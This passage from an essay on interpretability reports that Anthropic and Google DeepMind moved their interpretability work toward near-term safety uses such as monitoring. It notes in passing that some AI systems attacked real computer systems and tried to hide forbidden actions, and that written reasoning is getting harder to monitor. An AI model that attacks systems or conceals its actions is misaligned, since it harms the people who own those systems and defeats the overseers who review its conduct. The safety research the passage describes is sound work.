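Wider networks have more room to keep unrelated concepts apart, which should reduce interference. But general concepts could become harder to find if SAE features split in larger models as Cammarata's car neurons did.

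### A change of priorities at Anthropic

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities. The team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on work that should help with safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on more abstract descriptions of how models think.

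Several of the reasons concern urgency. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss signs of trouble. Lindsey gives Claude Mythos 5.2 as an example and cites an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Researchers investigating such incidents need to know what the model was representing when it acted.

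Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving easier. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on such translations, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would directly make advanced AI safer.

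These decisions are weak evidence about whether concept hierarchies exist in large models, because they also reflect how soon the laboratories need results. An incomplete ontology can still help with monitoring. For example, a correct branch for cyberattacks could group many specific warning signs under one general concept. But the ontology would have to work on the models that the laboratories deploy.
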